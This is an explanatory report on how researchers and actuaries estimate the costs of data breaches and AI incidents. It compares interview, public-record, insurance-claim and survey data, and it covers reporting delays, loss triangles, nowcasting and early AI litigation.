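Researchers on data breaches have tried to measure costs for two decades, and their methods fall into four groups.

Interviews are the best-known method of estimating breach costs. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. It interviewed more than 3,550 executives and security leaders, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). The breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), so the sample leaves out both the small breaches that make up most of the total and the huge ones.

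A second group of studies uses losses made public through lawsuits, company filings and freedom-of-information requests. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky used about 12,000 events from a database compiled from such sources. The 2022 and 2025 editions of Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* use later versions of the same database, as do Shevchenko and colleagues. Because these studies share a database, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies with independent data.

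Insurance claims come from companies that bought a policy and had a loss worth claiming. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. NetDiligence asks insurers to estimate the whole cost of each incident, including what the policy did not cover. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 38,181 American claims with recorded losses. It adds the deductible to the insured loss and excludes claims on which the insurer paid nothing.

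Finally, researchers can survey companies. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders for the security company Claroty. In the past year, 58% had experienced an attack on their operations, and 94% of that group reported a financial impact. Only 23% named an insurance claim among the consequences of their most significant incident.

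In the table, a dash means that the study's headline results do not include the figure.

| Study | Losses covered | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, interviews | Mid-sized breaches, 2025–26 | 602 | $4.99 million | – |
| Romanosky, public losses | Data breaches, 2004–15 | About 600 | $5.9 million | $170,000 |
| Cyentia Institute, public losses | Cyber events, 2012–21 | 1,893 | Over $25 million | $259,000 |
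| Cyentia Institute, public losses | Cyber events, 2015–24 | – | $14 million | $603,000 |
| NetDiligence, claims | Companies under $2 billion in revenue | 8,936 | $264,000 | – |
| NetDiligence, claims | Larger companies | 235 | $10.3 million | – |
| Verizon, claims | US companies, 2019–25 | 38,181 | Seven figures | $83,000 |
| Claroty's survey, in Hinton | Attacks on operations, past year | About 1,090 | $1.04 million | – |

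### Why the answers differ by a factor of 60

IBM's mean is 60 times Verizon's median, mostly because a mean is being compared with a median. Verizon deliberately left its own mean out of the study so that language models would not pick it up and spread it, but did disclose that the figure has seven digits. Verizon's mean is therefore at least 12 times its median, and IBM's mean is at most five times Verizon's.

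Company size could account for much of the rest. In Verizon's data, the median is about $38,000 for companies with less than $25 million in revenue and $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. Insurers with different customers also report very different averages for 2025. Chubb's average claim was about $4.4 million among American businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Coalition's was $116,000 across all its policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

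Even within one study, the mix of companies affects the mean cost. The mean across NetDiligence's two groups is about $0.52 million, with large companies making up 2.6% of claims. If they made up 10%, the mean would be $1.27 million, even though no incident had cost more.

How a loss becomes public has an even stronger effect. Cyentia Institute compared the 2024 losses in its own data with 2024 losses that the company Feedly had collected from current media coverage. The median was $950,000 in the first set and $28.5 million in the second, 30 times as high. Cyentia Institute's explanation is that its usual data supplier works for insurers, who also care about small losses, while the media concentrate on major ones. Public AI incident databases depend on the press, so the typical amount in them is probably far above the typical cost of an AI incident.

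The studies also count different things. In IBM's report, lost business together with detection and escalation makes up 63% of the cost. Lost business is partly a guess about customers who would otherwise have stayed. Public records mostly contain direct costs from filings or judgments, and insurance claims depend on what the policy covers. In NetDiligence's data, insurers paid only 32% of the incidents' total cost.

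One comparison suggests a much larger shortfall. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes how the company Cyberwrite compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims data. The losses ran up to 140 times the benchmark for the top claims. For large enterprises, that benchmark is $22 million, which only 2.5% of claims exceed. But Cyberwrite sells models for estimating such losses. Its comparison also concerns major attacks, so the factor of 140 shows how expensive a disaster can be and should not be applied to ordinary claims.

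The mean is unstable even within one database. Between the Cyentia Institute's two editions, the median more than doubled while the mean fell by over 40%. The earlier edition included a single $12 billion loss, which added $6.3 million to the average of 1,893 events. IBM keeps such jumps out of its average by including only mid-sized breaches, which makes it easier to compare one year with the next. But its $4.99 million average therefore describes only mid-sized breaches, and multiplying it by the number of all breaches would give a meaningless total.

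### What IBM found about AI

The best-known AI finding in IBM's 2026 edition is a cost of $6 million, which IBM describes in two ways. In its press release, IBM (2026) reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. On its web page for the report, IBM gives $6 million as the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which someone reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. Both averages could be $6 million, but more likely one description is wrong. Security Management's headline gave $6 million as the average for all breaches.

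If the press release is right, at most about 150 of the 602 breaches were AI-enabled, and their extra cost comes to roughly $150 million. Ten breaches that each cost $15 million more than average would account for all of it. Attackers may also use AI more often against large companies, whose breaches would have been expensive anyway.

The other findings concern companies' own use of AI. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, more than doubled to 43%. An incident can involve shadow AI without AI having caused the loss, so we can't attribute 43% of the cost to it. Claims Journal reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. To know whether such controls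 help, we would need the same percentage for organisations that had no breach.

### The trouble with a price per record

A common shortcut for estimating a breach's cost is to divide the average cost of a breach by the average number of stolen records, then multiply the result by the number of records stolen in that breach. One such calculation multiplied $150 by 33 billion records and put the cost of badly configured cloud storage at $5 trillion. Cyentia Institute's 2022 study later tested a published figure of $161 per record. In its data, a quarter of breaches cost less than $8 per record, and another quarter cost more than $4,376.

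The flat price fails because cost grows more slowly than the number of records. A company needs lawyers and investigators whether it lost ten thousand records or ten million, and the ten-millionth notification email costs almost nothing. A better model is

cost = a × records^b

with b below 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line,

log(cost) = log(a) + b × log(records)

so an analyst can estimate b as the slope of an ordinary regression. Cyentia Institute publishes the probabilities that a breach of a given size will cost at least $10,000, $100,000 and so on. They correspond to a median cost of about $23,000 × records^0.30. Romanosky's regression on the older data gave almost the same exponent, 0.29. With b at 0.30, ten times as many records only double the cost.

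| Records | Flat price of $161 | Median from the formula | Median per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.6 million | $0.36 million | $36 |
| 1 million | $161 million | $1.5 million | $1.45 |
| 100 million | $16.1 billion | $5.8 million | $0.06 |

The two methods give the same estimate for a breach of about 1,200 records. The flat price is too low for smaller breaches and too high for larger ones. Cyentia Institute makes a mistake when it suggests a median cost of about $1 million for a breach of 100 million records, because its own probabilities give such a breach a 75% chance of costing more.

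The formula predicts the median cost, but the costs of equally large breaches vary so much that the mean is roughly 33 times higher, if the costs follow the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that Cyentia Institute fitted. For a million records, the median is $1.5 million and the mean is near $48 million. The formula's exponent may also be too low. A small breach usually gets a public cost only if something went badly wrong, such as a large lawsuit, while a huge breach attracts enough attention for even a modest cost to become public. This raises the fitted line for small breaches and makes it flatter overall. The relationship is even weaker in claims data, where NetDiligence finds that the number of exposed records doesn't correlate well with cost.

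Whether a price per affected user or per faulty answer works for AI incidents depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives a million people the wrong opening hours, the company corrects one setting, so the exponent b is close to zero for its own costs. If a medical system injures people, the hundredth injury is as bad as the first, so the victims' losses grow in proportion to their number and b is close to 1. An exponent estimated from data breaches therefore can't simply be applied to AI incidents.

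### How a few answers make a survey total

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that most survey estimates of cybercrime losses were worthless. One false answer among a thousand hardly affects an election poll, where every answer counts equally, but it can distort a loss survey, where each answer counts in proportion to the amount claimed. They pointed out that if one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, extrapolating to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national total. Nobody checks whether that person remembered the amount correctly or typed an extra zero.

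The errors also don't cancel out. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so a respondent who lost nothing can only err by reporting too much. Most respondents lost little or nothing, so most of the possible errors raise the total.

An invented survey of 500 companies shows both effects. No loss is reported by 450 companies, 49 report $100,000 each, and one reports $20 million, for a total of $24.9 million. Extrapolated to an economy with 50,000 companies, the total becomes $2.5 billion, 80% of it from one answer. If that company's true loss was $2 million, the estimate falls to $690 million. If five of the 450 companies without a loss mistakenly report a failed project as a $1 million loss, they add $5 million to the sample, which is more than the 49 genuine small losses combined.

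Florêncio and Herley's critics can reply that large losses are real and that discarding every outlier would bias the total downwards. This is a serious objection when losses have a heavy tail. Unverified answers are still unreliable, though, so the objection is a reason to verify the largest ones individually and to publish how much of the total they contribute.

One of the most quoted figures on companies' AI losses comes from a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY of 975 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of these executives, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY conservatively estimated the average loss at $4.4 million.

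The average implies a total loss of about $4.3 billion. The 64% of companies that lost more than $1 million must account for at least $0.6 billion of this. The other $3.7 billion could be spread widely, or it could come from 37 companies that lost $100 million each, fewer than 4% of the sample. The average fails Florêncio and Herley's test because the headline figures fit either case, but the 64% figure passes because a single exaggerated answer can change it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

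The share has a different problem, which is that the executives had to decide for themselves what counted as an AI loss. The most common risks they named included failures to comply with AI rules and setbacks to sustainability goals, and neither has an obvious monetary cost. Losses at 99% of large companies are also hard to reconcile with Allianz's small number of confirmed AI claims, even allowing for uninsured and mislabelled losses. EY also sells advice on managing AI risks. The survey is decent evidence that executives at large companies think AI has cost them money, but it gives only weak support for any estimate of the amount.

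The same objection applies to Claroty's average. If it covers the roughly 1,090 respondents with a financial impact, their losses total about $1.1 billion, and a single $500 million loss would make up nearly half of that total. NetDiligence's data include a claim larger than $500 million.

### Filling in the missing amounts

When only some incidents have a known cost, an analyst can impute the others, which means predicting each missing cost from similar incidents whose cost is known. The analyst usually starts by regressing the logarithm of cost on what the database records, such as the type of harm, the number of victims, the company's revenue and perhaps the MIT severity score, and then uses the regression to predict the missing costs.

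Using the bare prediction would lose the tail. For 100 breaches of a million records each, filling in the median of $1.5 million gives a total of about $150 million, although the formula above implies an expected total of almost $5 billion. The analyst therefore adds a random error to each prediction, drawn from the spread of the known costs. In multiple imputation, the analyst repeats this to create m completed datasets and averages the m results. The variance of the final estimate is

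T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within the datasets and B is the variance between them. B measures how much the answer depends on the amounts that the analyst had to fill in.

All of this assumes that, among incidents that look the same in the database, whether the amount is public doesn't depend on how large it is. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random." Confidential settlements are likely to violate it, because a company has more reason to pay for secrecy when the sum is large enough to encourage other plaintiffs.

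Suppose 100 lawsuits end in settlements.

| Size of settlement | Number | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| $10 million | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The true total is $109 million. The public settlements add up to $28 million, an average of about $341,000 each. Using that average for the 18 confidential ones brings the total to $34 million, less than a third of the true figure. Multiple imputation doesn't help. It would produce a narrow range around the wrong total, because only 2 of the 82 public settlements are large, and the chance of drawing eight or more large ones for the 18 missing amounts is far below one in a million.

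More detail in the database can solve the problem. If all ten large cases involved a death and none of the others did, the analyst would fill in $10 million for each of the eight hidden death cases and recover the full $109 million. But the estimate would still be biased if hidden death cases settled for more than public ones. If the two public cases had settled for $2 million each and the eight hidden ones for $12 million each, the true total would still be $109 million, but the imputed total would be $29 million. For deaths that families attribute to chatbots, the Character.AI settlements give an analyst even less data, so the model would have to use figures from other kinds of cases, such as the leaked Cruise settlement.

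How much larger the hidden amounts are can't be determined from the data, so the estimate should multiply the imputed amounts by a factor k and show how the total changes with it. In the example with 100 lawsuits, the total is $34 million if k is 1, $59 million if it is 5 and $108 million if it is 13. Share prices fell about five times as much for withheld cyberattacks as for disclosed ones, which hints at the scale of k, though share prices are only a loose guide to settlements.

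Liability insurers could supply a better value of k, since they pay many of the confidential settlements and know the amounts. They could publish the average ratio of confidential to public settlements for each type of harm without identifying the parties.

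## Losses that are settled years later

The recorded cost of an incident may be incomplete because payments can continue for years, and many incidents have cost nothing so far only because nobody has sued yet. Adding up the payments to date therefore underestimates the total, and the shortfall is largest for the most recent years.

### Four delays

Four delays separate a harm from the last payment for it. Someone has to discover the harm, and someone has to report it to an insurer, a regulator or the press. A victim has to file a lawsuit, and the lawsuit has to end in a payment. Until the report, the incident is missing from the count, and actuaries call its losses "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. Once someone reports it, the incident is in the count, but its recorded amount is zero or too low until the lawsuits are over.

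The delays have different causes, so one can shrink while another grows. For example, better monitoring helps a company discover failures sooner but does not reduce court backlogs.

In each of the following cases, at least six years passed between the first harm and the latest step.

| | Anthropic's pirated books | Benavides v. Tesla | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2021–22 | April 2019 | 2015–19 |
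| Discovery and report | Partly through the lawsuit | Same day | Press reports from late 2016 |
| Lawsuit | August 2024 | 2021 | 2019 |
| First settlement or verdict | September 2025 | August 2025 | November 2020 |
| Afterwards | Instalments until September 2027 | Tesla said it would appeal | Second settlement, September 2025 |

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries while collecting training data, but its downloads from 2021 led to no settlement costs until four years later. In June 2025 the judge in a lawsuit brought by authors ruled that fair use did not excuse the pirated library copies, and in July he allowed the authors to sue as a class. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion on 5 September, and the judge gave preliminary approval on 25 September. *Legal and Accountability Voids*, an overview of AI litigation, puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly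 500,000 books. The first $300 million was due within days of the preliminary approval.

In the Tesla case, the harm was known immediately, but the verdict took more than six years. A driver using the company's Autopilot software in Florida dropped his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at 33%, then added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. A database in 2024 would have listed the crash with no legal cost to the company.

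Under Robodebt, which was simple automation rather than AI, the Australian government spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any mismatch with the person's own reports as a sign of debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits.

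The case is still useful because its cost kept growing after it seemed settled. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission later published new evidence about what officials had known. The victims reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. An analyst who recorded A$112 million as the final compensation in 2021 would have understated it by a factor of about five.

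### Projecting payments with a triangle

Actuaries estimate the ultimate loss from how payments for earlier years grew. They sort payments by the year of the incident and the time that had passed since. The figures in this invented example are total payments so far, in millions of dollars, at the end of 2025.

| Year of incident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
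| 2024 | 14 | 35 | |
| 2025 | 20 | | |

The first column compares the years at the same age and shows losses doubling from 2023 to 2025. The right-hand column gives the total paid for each year, which is $40 million for 2023, $35 million so far for 2024, and $20 million so far for 2025. A chart of these totals would show losses halving over the same period, because payments for the later years are incomplete.

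The standard correction is the chain-ladder method. It calculates how much payments grew from one age to the next, using every year for which both figures exist:

growth from year 1 to year 2 = (25 + 35) / (10 + 14) = 2.5

growth from year 2 to year 3 = 40 / 25 = 1.6

It then assumes that the more recent years will grow by the same factors. The $35 million for 2024 has one growth step left, so its ultimate loss is $35 million × 1.6 = $56 million. The $20 million for 2025 has two steps left, so its ultimate loss is $20 million × 2.5 × 1.6 = $80 million.

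| Year of incident | Paid so far | Estimated ultimate | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2024 | 35 | 56 | 21 |
| 2025 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| All | 95 | 176 | 81 |

The $95 million paid so far becomes $176 million. The $81 million difference includes both IBNR losses and further payments on incidents the insurer already knows about.

In such a small triangle, a single payment can change the estimates substantially. The factor of 1.6 comes from 2023 alone. If $10 million of that year's payments came from one unusual settlement in the third year, the factor without it would be 1.2, and the total would be $142 million. The settlement therefore adds $34 million to the estimates for 2024 and 2025, even though it is unrelated to those years.

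The example also assumes that all payments end after three years. If another 20% arrived later, the total would be $211 million. An actuary with a longer claims history can estimate this extra growth, but no insurer has one for generative AI. The Tesla verdict would have fallen outside a three-year triangle.

### Adding an outside expectation

The chain ladder works worst for the newest year, because it multiplies the smallest amount of data by the largest factor. An extra $1 million paid in 2025 would raise that year's estimate by $4 million. If nobody had paid anything yet, the estimate would be zero, no matter how many lawsuits were pending.

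In 1972 the actuaries Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson proposed a method that is less sensitive to early payments. It starts with a prior expectation of the year's total loss, based on something other than the payments so far. The estimate is

ultimate = paid so far + prior expectation × share not yet paid

In the example, cumulative payments grow to 2.5 × 1.6 = 4 times the first-year amount, so 25% of the total is paid in the first year and 75% later. If the prior expectation for 2025 is $60 million and $20 million has been paid, the estimated ultimate loss is 20 + 60 × 0.75 = $65 million, compared with the chain ladder's $80 million. This estimate is a weighted average, with 25% of the weight on the chain ladder and 75% on the prior. A year later, when payments should have reached 62.5% of the total, the chain ladder's weight would rise to 62.5%. If nothing had been paid in 2025,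 the method would give $45 million instead of the chain ladder's zero.

Both methods still assume the old payment pattern will continue. If AI lawsuits are taking longer, the $20 million paid for 2025 might be only 15% of the total. If companies have started to settle early, it might be 40%. The table below shows how much each change would affect the 2025 estimates.

| Share paid in the first year | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, prior of 60 |
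|---|---|---|
| 15% | $133 million | $71 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $65 million |
| 40% | $50 million | $56 million |

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimates vary much less, but only because they depend mostly on the prior. With a prior of $120 million and the original 25%, the estimate would be $110 million. Car insurers can base a good prior on decades of similar claims, but AI has no equivalent. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) warns that past data will often be a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks, partly because of the pace of change and the lack of standard data collection.

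AI payment patterns will probably change, partly because the mix of claims is changing. An injured person's lawsuit takes longer to resolve than a refund for a chatbot's wrong answer. If the 2023 row of a triangle consists mostly of refunds and the 2025 row mostly of injuries, the growth factors from 2023 will be too low for 2025.

Court rulings can also affect every row at once. If an appeals court decides that a common use of copyrighted text is illegal, companies may settle claims from 2022, 2023 and 2024 in the same few months. The chain ladder would project that burst of payments onto later years as if it were normal growth. If the court decides that the use is legal, many open claims will end with no payment.

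A large settlement can also make a growth factor impossible to calculate. In a triangle for Anthropic's downloads, the payments for 2021 would have gone from zero to hundreds of millions of dollars in one step, so calculating the factor would require dividing by zero.

Hinton reports Allianz's finding that most insurers are not set up to track AI-driven claims, so they can't yet build a loss triangle for AI. Until they can, it is more defensible to use the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method with separate priors for different harms, such as copyright infringement and physical injury. Each prior could be the amount of use multiplied by an expected loss per use, and the analyst would have to show how much the estimate changes when the prior changes.

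### Estimating how many incidents are still to surface

Researchers have tested similar corrections on the number of data breaches, where the dates are better than the costs. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, used

corrected count = reported count / F(a)

where F(a) is the share of incidents that become known within a months. This is the same reweighting as for unreported incidents, except that the reporting probability depends on an incident's age instead of its size.

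F is hard to estimate because recent incidents are on record only if they surfaced quickly. Averaging the observed delays would therefore make reporting look faster than it is. The algorithm starts with the longest delays, which only the oldest incidents can show, and works towards shorter ones. At each step it divides the number of incidents with a given delay by the estimated number that were old enough to show it.

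Companies seemed to discover between 8% and 18% of incidents right away, and the others surfaced much later. Marriott's breach, for example, dates from 2014 but became public in 2018. In the raw data, cyber incidents declined from 2016, but the numbers corrected for these delays rose.

Sangari and Dallal then checked their forecasts against reports from the following year. The corrections made at the end of 2017 were too low for the more recent months. Most of those made at the end of 2018 were too high, although those for the most recent months were close. The direction of the corrected trend agrees with insurers' reports, but the exact counts are less reliable. Small errors in F matter most for new incidents. If only 3% have surfaced instead of 6%, the corrected count doubles, but a difference between 93% and 96% barely changes it.

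A changing F is a bigger problem than an uncertain one. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* that F does change. They used breach notices that companies must send to the attorneys general of eight American states, because counts in commercial databases can rise when the press pays more attention or the publisher adds a source.

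The average reporting delay for breaches affecting more than 500 Californians rose from 2.8 quarters at the start of 2012 to 3.4 quarters at the end of 2021. For small breaches in Indiana, it rose from 2.2 to 2.9 quarters after 2017. Montana's average fell slightly. But the share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell in all the states, from an average of more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021.

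An analyst who applied the 2017 pattern to a new quarter in 2021 would have estimated about half the true number. With 30 breaches reported so far, dividing by the 2017 share of 30% gives 100, while dividing by the 2021 share of 15% gives 200. The error is hard to notice because slower reporting looks like an improvement in security. After correcting for the delays, Avanzi and colleagues found that breaches were fairly stable until 2020 and then increased.

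Some delays were temporary. For small breaches that happened in Montana in the first quarter of 2020, the average delay was 3.4 quarters instead of the expected 2.6. In Indiana, small-breach notices were 24% below the model's prediction in the last quarter of 2017 and 31% above it in the next quarter. An analyst working at the end of 2017 could have mistaken the backlog for a decline in small breaches.

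Most of the states do not publish the date a company discovered the breach, so the study can't separate the first two delays. The distinction matters for policy because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does nothing about attacks nobody has noticed.

### What a nowcast adds

A nowcast estimates the present from incomplete reports. Epidemiologists use the technique to estimate current infections before all the test results arrive. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) applies it to breaches collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit. The model lets the number of reports vary with the month of the breach and the length of the reporting delay. Because it is Bayesian, it produces a range of likely totals as well as a single estimate.

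The researchers fitted the model to what was known at the end of 2022 and checked it against reports from 2023. Each dollar figure they published is a number of breaches multiplied by IBM's average of $4.35 million per breach.

| Month of breach | Known at the end of 2022 | Nowcast | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 123 | 140 | 140 |
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October 2022 | 74 | 139 | 129 |
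| November 2022 | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December 2022 | 155 | 264.5 | 272 |
| All of 2022 | 1,309 | 1,722 | 1,681 |

The uncorrected number for the year was 22% too low, while the nowcast was 2% too high. Fewer than half of November's breaches were known at the end of the year, but the nowcast for that month came within 6%. The nowcast was least accurate for September, which it overestimated by 14%.

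The comparison with older methods is less convincing. On the researchers' measure of typical error, the nowcast scored 3.0, an ordinary chain ladder 26.1, and the actuary Thomas Mack's version of the chain ladder 7.2. Mack's version normally gives the same central forecast as the ordinary one, so the score of 26.1 probably reflects how the researchers set up the ordinary method. Mack's score is therefore the fairer benchmark, though the nowcast's error was still lower.

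Xu and colleagues also describe their data inconsistently. They report 859 breaches for 2018 to 2023, yet their figures for 2022 alone imply almost twice as many. They may have applied some exclusions to one set and not the other. They also left out every breach that took more than a year to surface, so the "final" numbers exclude cases like Marriott's. Because they assume every breach costs the same, their dollar totals can't show whether late-reported breaches are more expensive.

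Researchers could try the same corrections for reporting delay on the AI Incident Database, which records both when an incident happened and when articles about it appeared. This would estimate how many incidents the press will eventually cover, but no delay correction can count losses that are never reported, such as those of a customer who never learns that a chatbot misled them.

### The AI lawsuits so far

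Lawsuits also help show which losses are coming, but counts depend on how the lawsuits are defined. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo, a start-up that insures companies against AI lawsuits, counted more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), filings grew by 59% from 2023 to 2024 and by 137% from 2024 to 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, which here include privacy violations, 10.2%.

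The report also gives a longer-term increase of 978%. Risk & Insurance dates this increase from 2021, but Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) dates it from 2012. Since the count begins in 2020, 2012 is probably a typo for 2021.

If these growth rates refer to new lawsuits per year, about half of the 700 cases were filed in 2025. The Tesla case took roughly four years from filing to verdict. At that pace, the 2025 lawsuits would reach verdicts around 2029, so the payments made so far come mostly from a much smaller number of older cases.

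Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025) cites a median of $4 million for settled AI lawsuits, also from Testudo. A median can't be scaled up to a total when a few cases dominate. Multiplying this one by 700 lawsuits would give $2.8 billion, and the Anthropic settlement alone is more than half of that. Cases that settle early may also differ from those still open, since lawyers usually need longer for severe injuries and disputed facts. Many settlement amounts are secret. Some of the 700 lawsuits, however, will fail and cost only legal fees.

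A separate study found far fewer lawsuits. It covered 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, and companies deploying AI in their own business barely appear in its data yet, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). These counts mean that 35% of incidents led to a lawsuit only if each lawsuit came from a different one of the 713 incidents. Deployers may be nearly absent because they cause less harm, or because their customers have not yet discovered the harm or sued. In the second case, an insurer that relied on the low number would charge deployers too little.

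### Which harms reach a judge

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, compared incidents with written opinions by American federal judges. They searched a government archive in April 2026 for opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and found 559 in which it played a real part in the dispute. Of these, 217 concerned the use of AI in legal work, such as court filings with AI-generated text. The table compares the other 342 opinions with about 990 classified entries in the AI Incident Database.

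| Incident type | Incidents | Closest type of dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures and safety problems | 261 | No clear equivalent | – |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 193 | Spread over several types | – |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 | Justice and equity | 22 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 84 | No clear equivalent | – |
| Privacy and security | 76 | Data protection | 43 |
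| Devaluation of human work | 2 | Intellectual property | 135 |

The remaining opinions concerned consumer protection (86), harmful conduct (38) and competition (18). Discrimination accounts for about 15% of the incidents but 6% of the 342 opinions, while intellectual property accounts for almost none of the incidents but 39% of the opinions. The first large settlements therefore reflect which claims fit existing law more than which harms are most common.

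Yu and Hutson attribute part of the gap to legal obstacles, such as arbitration clauses and the need to prove an intent to discriminate. They also suggest that some technologies, including generative AI, are too new for many incidents to have reached the federal courts. If a harm is just slow to reach court, its legal cost will grow, and an analyst should add an allowance for it. But if the victims have no legal claim, the AI actor's legal cost may stay near zero while the victims' loss remains. Court opinions alone can't show which explanation applies, but repeating the count for incidents of the same age would help. If discrimination incidents from 2018 still had few opinions by 2026, delay would be an unlikely explanation.

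The number of court opinions is also an imperfect measure of the number of lawsuits. One case can produce several opinions, a case that settles early may produce none, and the archive excludes state courts. The search would also miss opinions in which the judge wrote "algorithm" instead of a search term. GPT-5 sorted most of the opinions, though its topic labels agreed well with human judgement in a sample of 50.

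### Asbestos and the longest delays

Asbestos shows how misleading a short payment history can be. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Insurers that covered manufacturers in the 1950s were still paying claims on those policies half a century later. The research organisation RAND counted about 730,000 American claimants by the end of 2002 and estimated that the litigation had cost about $70 billion in total. A triangle drawn up in 1965 would have contained almost no payments for the disease, too few for any growth factor to produce a figure of that size.

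Some AI harms could also lead to claims years later. For example, if heavy chatbot use in childhood affected people's social development, the effects might take years to appear, and a product used by millions would then produce many claims at once. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the small number of claims today is not evidence against it.

Asbestos is a poor comparison for most AI incidents, though. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, while a car crash, a deleted database or a wrongly refused loan does its damage at once. Mesothelioma also has few causes other than asbestos, so a patient can connect the disease to an exposure 40 years earlier. A person whom an algorithm rejected for a job in 2026 has no comparable evidence. By 2036 the employer may have replaced the model and deleted its records, and the legal deadline for suing may have passed. A long delay in discovering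 an AI harm is therefore more likely to lead to no claim than to a late one.

Insurance contracts have changed too. The old asbestos policies generally covered harm that happened while the policy was in force, even if the claim came decades later. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, is "claims-made", which means it generally covers claims brought during the policy period. This protects the insurer from claims that arrive decades later, but its accounts could be nearly complete while victims are still discovering their losses.

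## Losses that fall on others

Even after the last claim closes, the recorded cost of an incident includes only what somebody had to pay. It leaves out the losses borne by people who have no legal claim, or whose claim is worth less than a lawyer's fee.

### Four kinds of cost

In 2011 a report for the British government put the national cost of cybercrime at £27 billion a year, most of it from stolen company secrets and espionage. Few experts believed the figure, and the Ministry of Defence asked for a better account. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), written in response, separated four quantities. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to AI.

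| Quantity | In cybercrime | In AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | What the offender takes in | Proceeds of AI-enabled fraud (accidents have none) |
| Direct losses | What the victims of a particular crime lose | Injuries, lost contracts, deleted data |
| Indirect losses | What society loses because the crime exists, such as lower use of online banking | Useful systems that people avoid, genuine videos that nobody believes |
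| Defence costs | Prevention and policing | Testing, human review, phone calls to check for deepfakes |

"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime", by Anderson and colleagues, defines the cost to society as the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. It leaves out criminal revenue because the stolen money is already part of the victims' direct losses. Stolen money is strictly a transfer, so counting it as a cost to society gives the thief's gain no weight. An analyst can treat AI-enabled fraud the same way, but should state that assumption.

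Offenders often earn far less than they cost everyone else. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion. Anderson and colleagues (2012) estimate that, for new kinds of cybercrime as a whole, indirect and defence costs are at least ten times the criminals' earnings. Seven years later, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reached much the same conclusion. In a slide presentation, the co-author Clayton (2020) gave an even wider gap, with about 10 cents lost per person and $100 spent on defence. Those figures probably overstate the gap, since the 2012 study put criminals' total earnings at a couple of dollars per person.

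The factor of ten is rough. The new crimes in the 2012 study total about $2.5 billion a year worldwide, and the costs of the infrastructure behind them, such as antivirus software and cleaning infected computers, total about $25 billion. But $20 billion of that comes from two round figures of $10 billion each, one of which the researchers consider reliable only to an order of magnitude. If both were half as large, the ratio would be six. Anderson and colleagues refused to publish totals for this reason.

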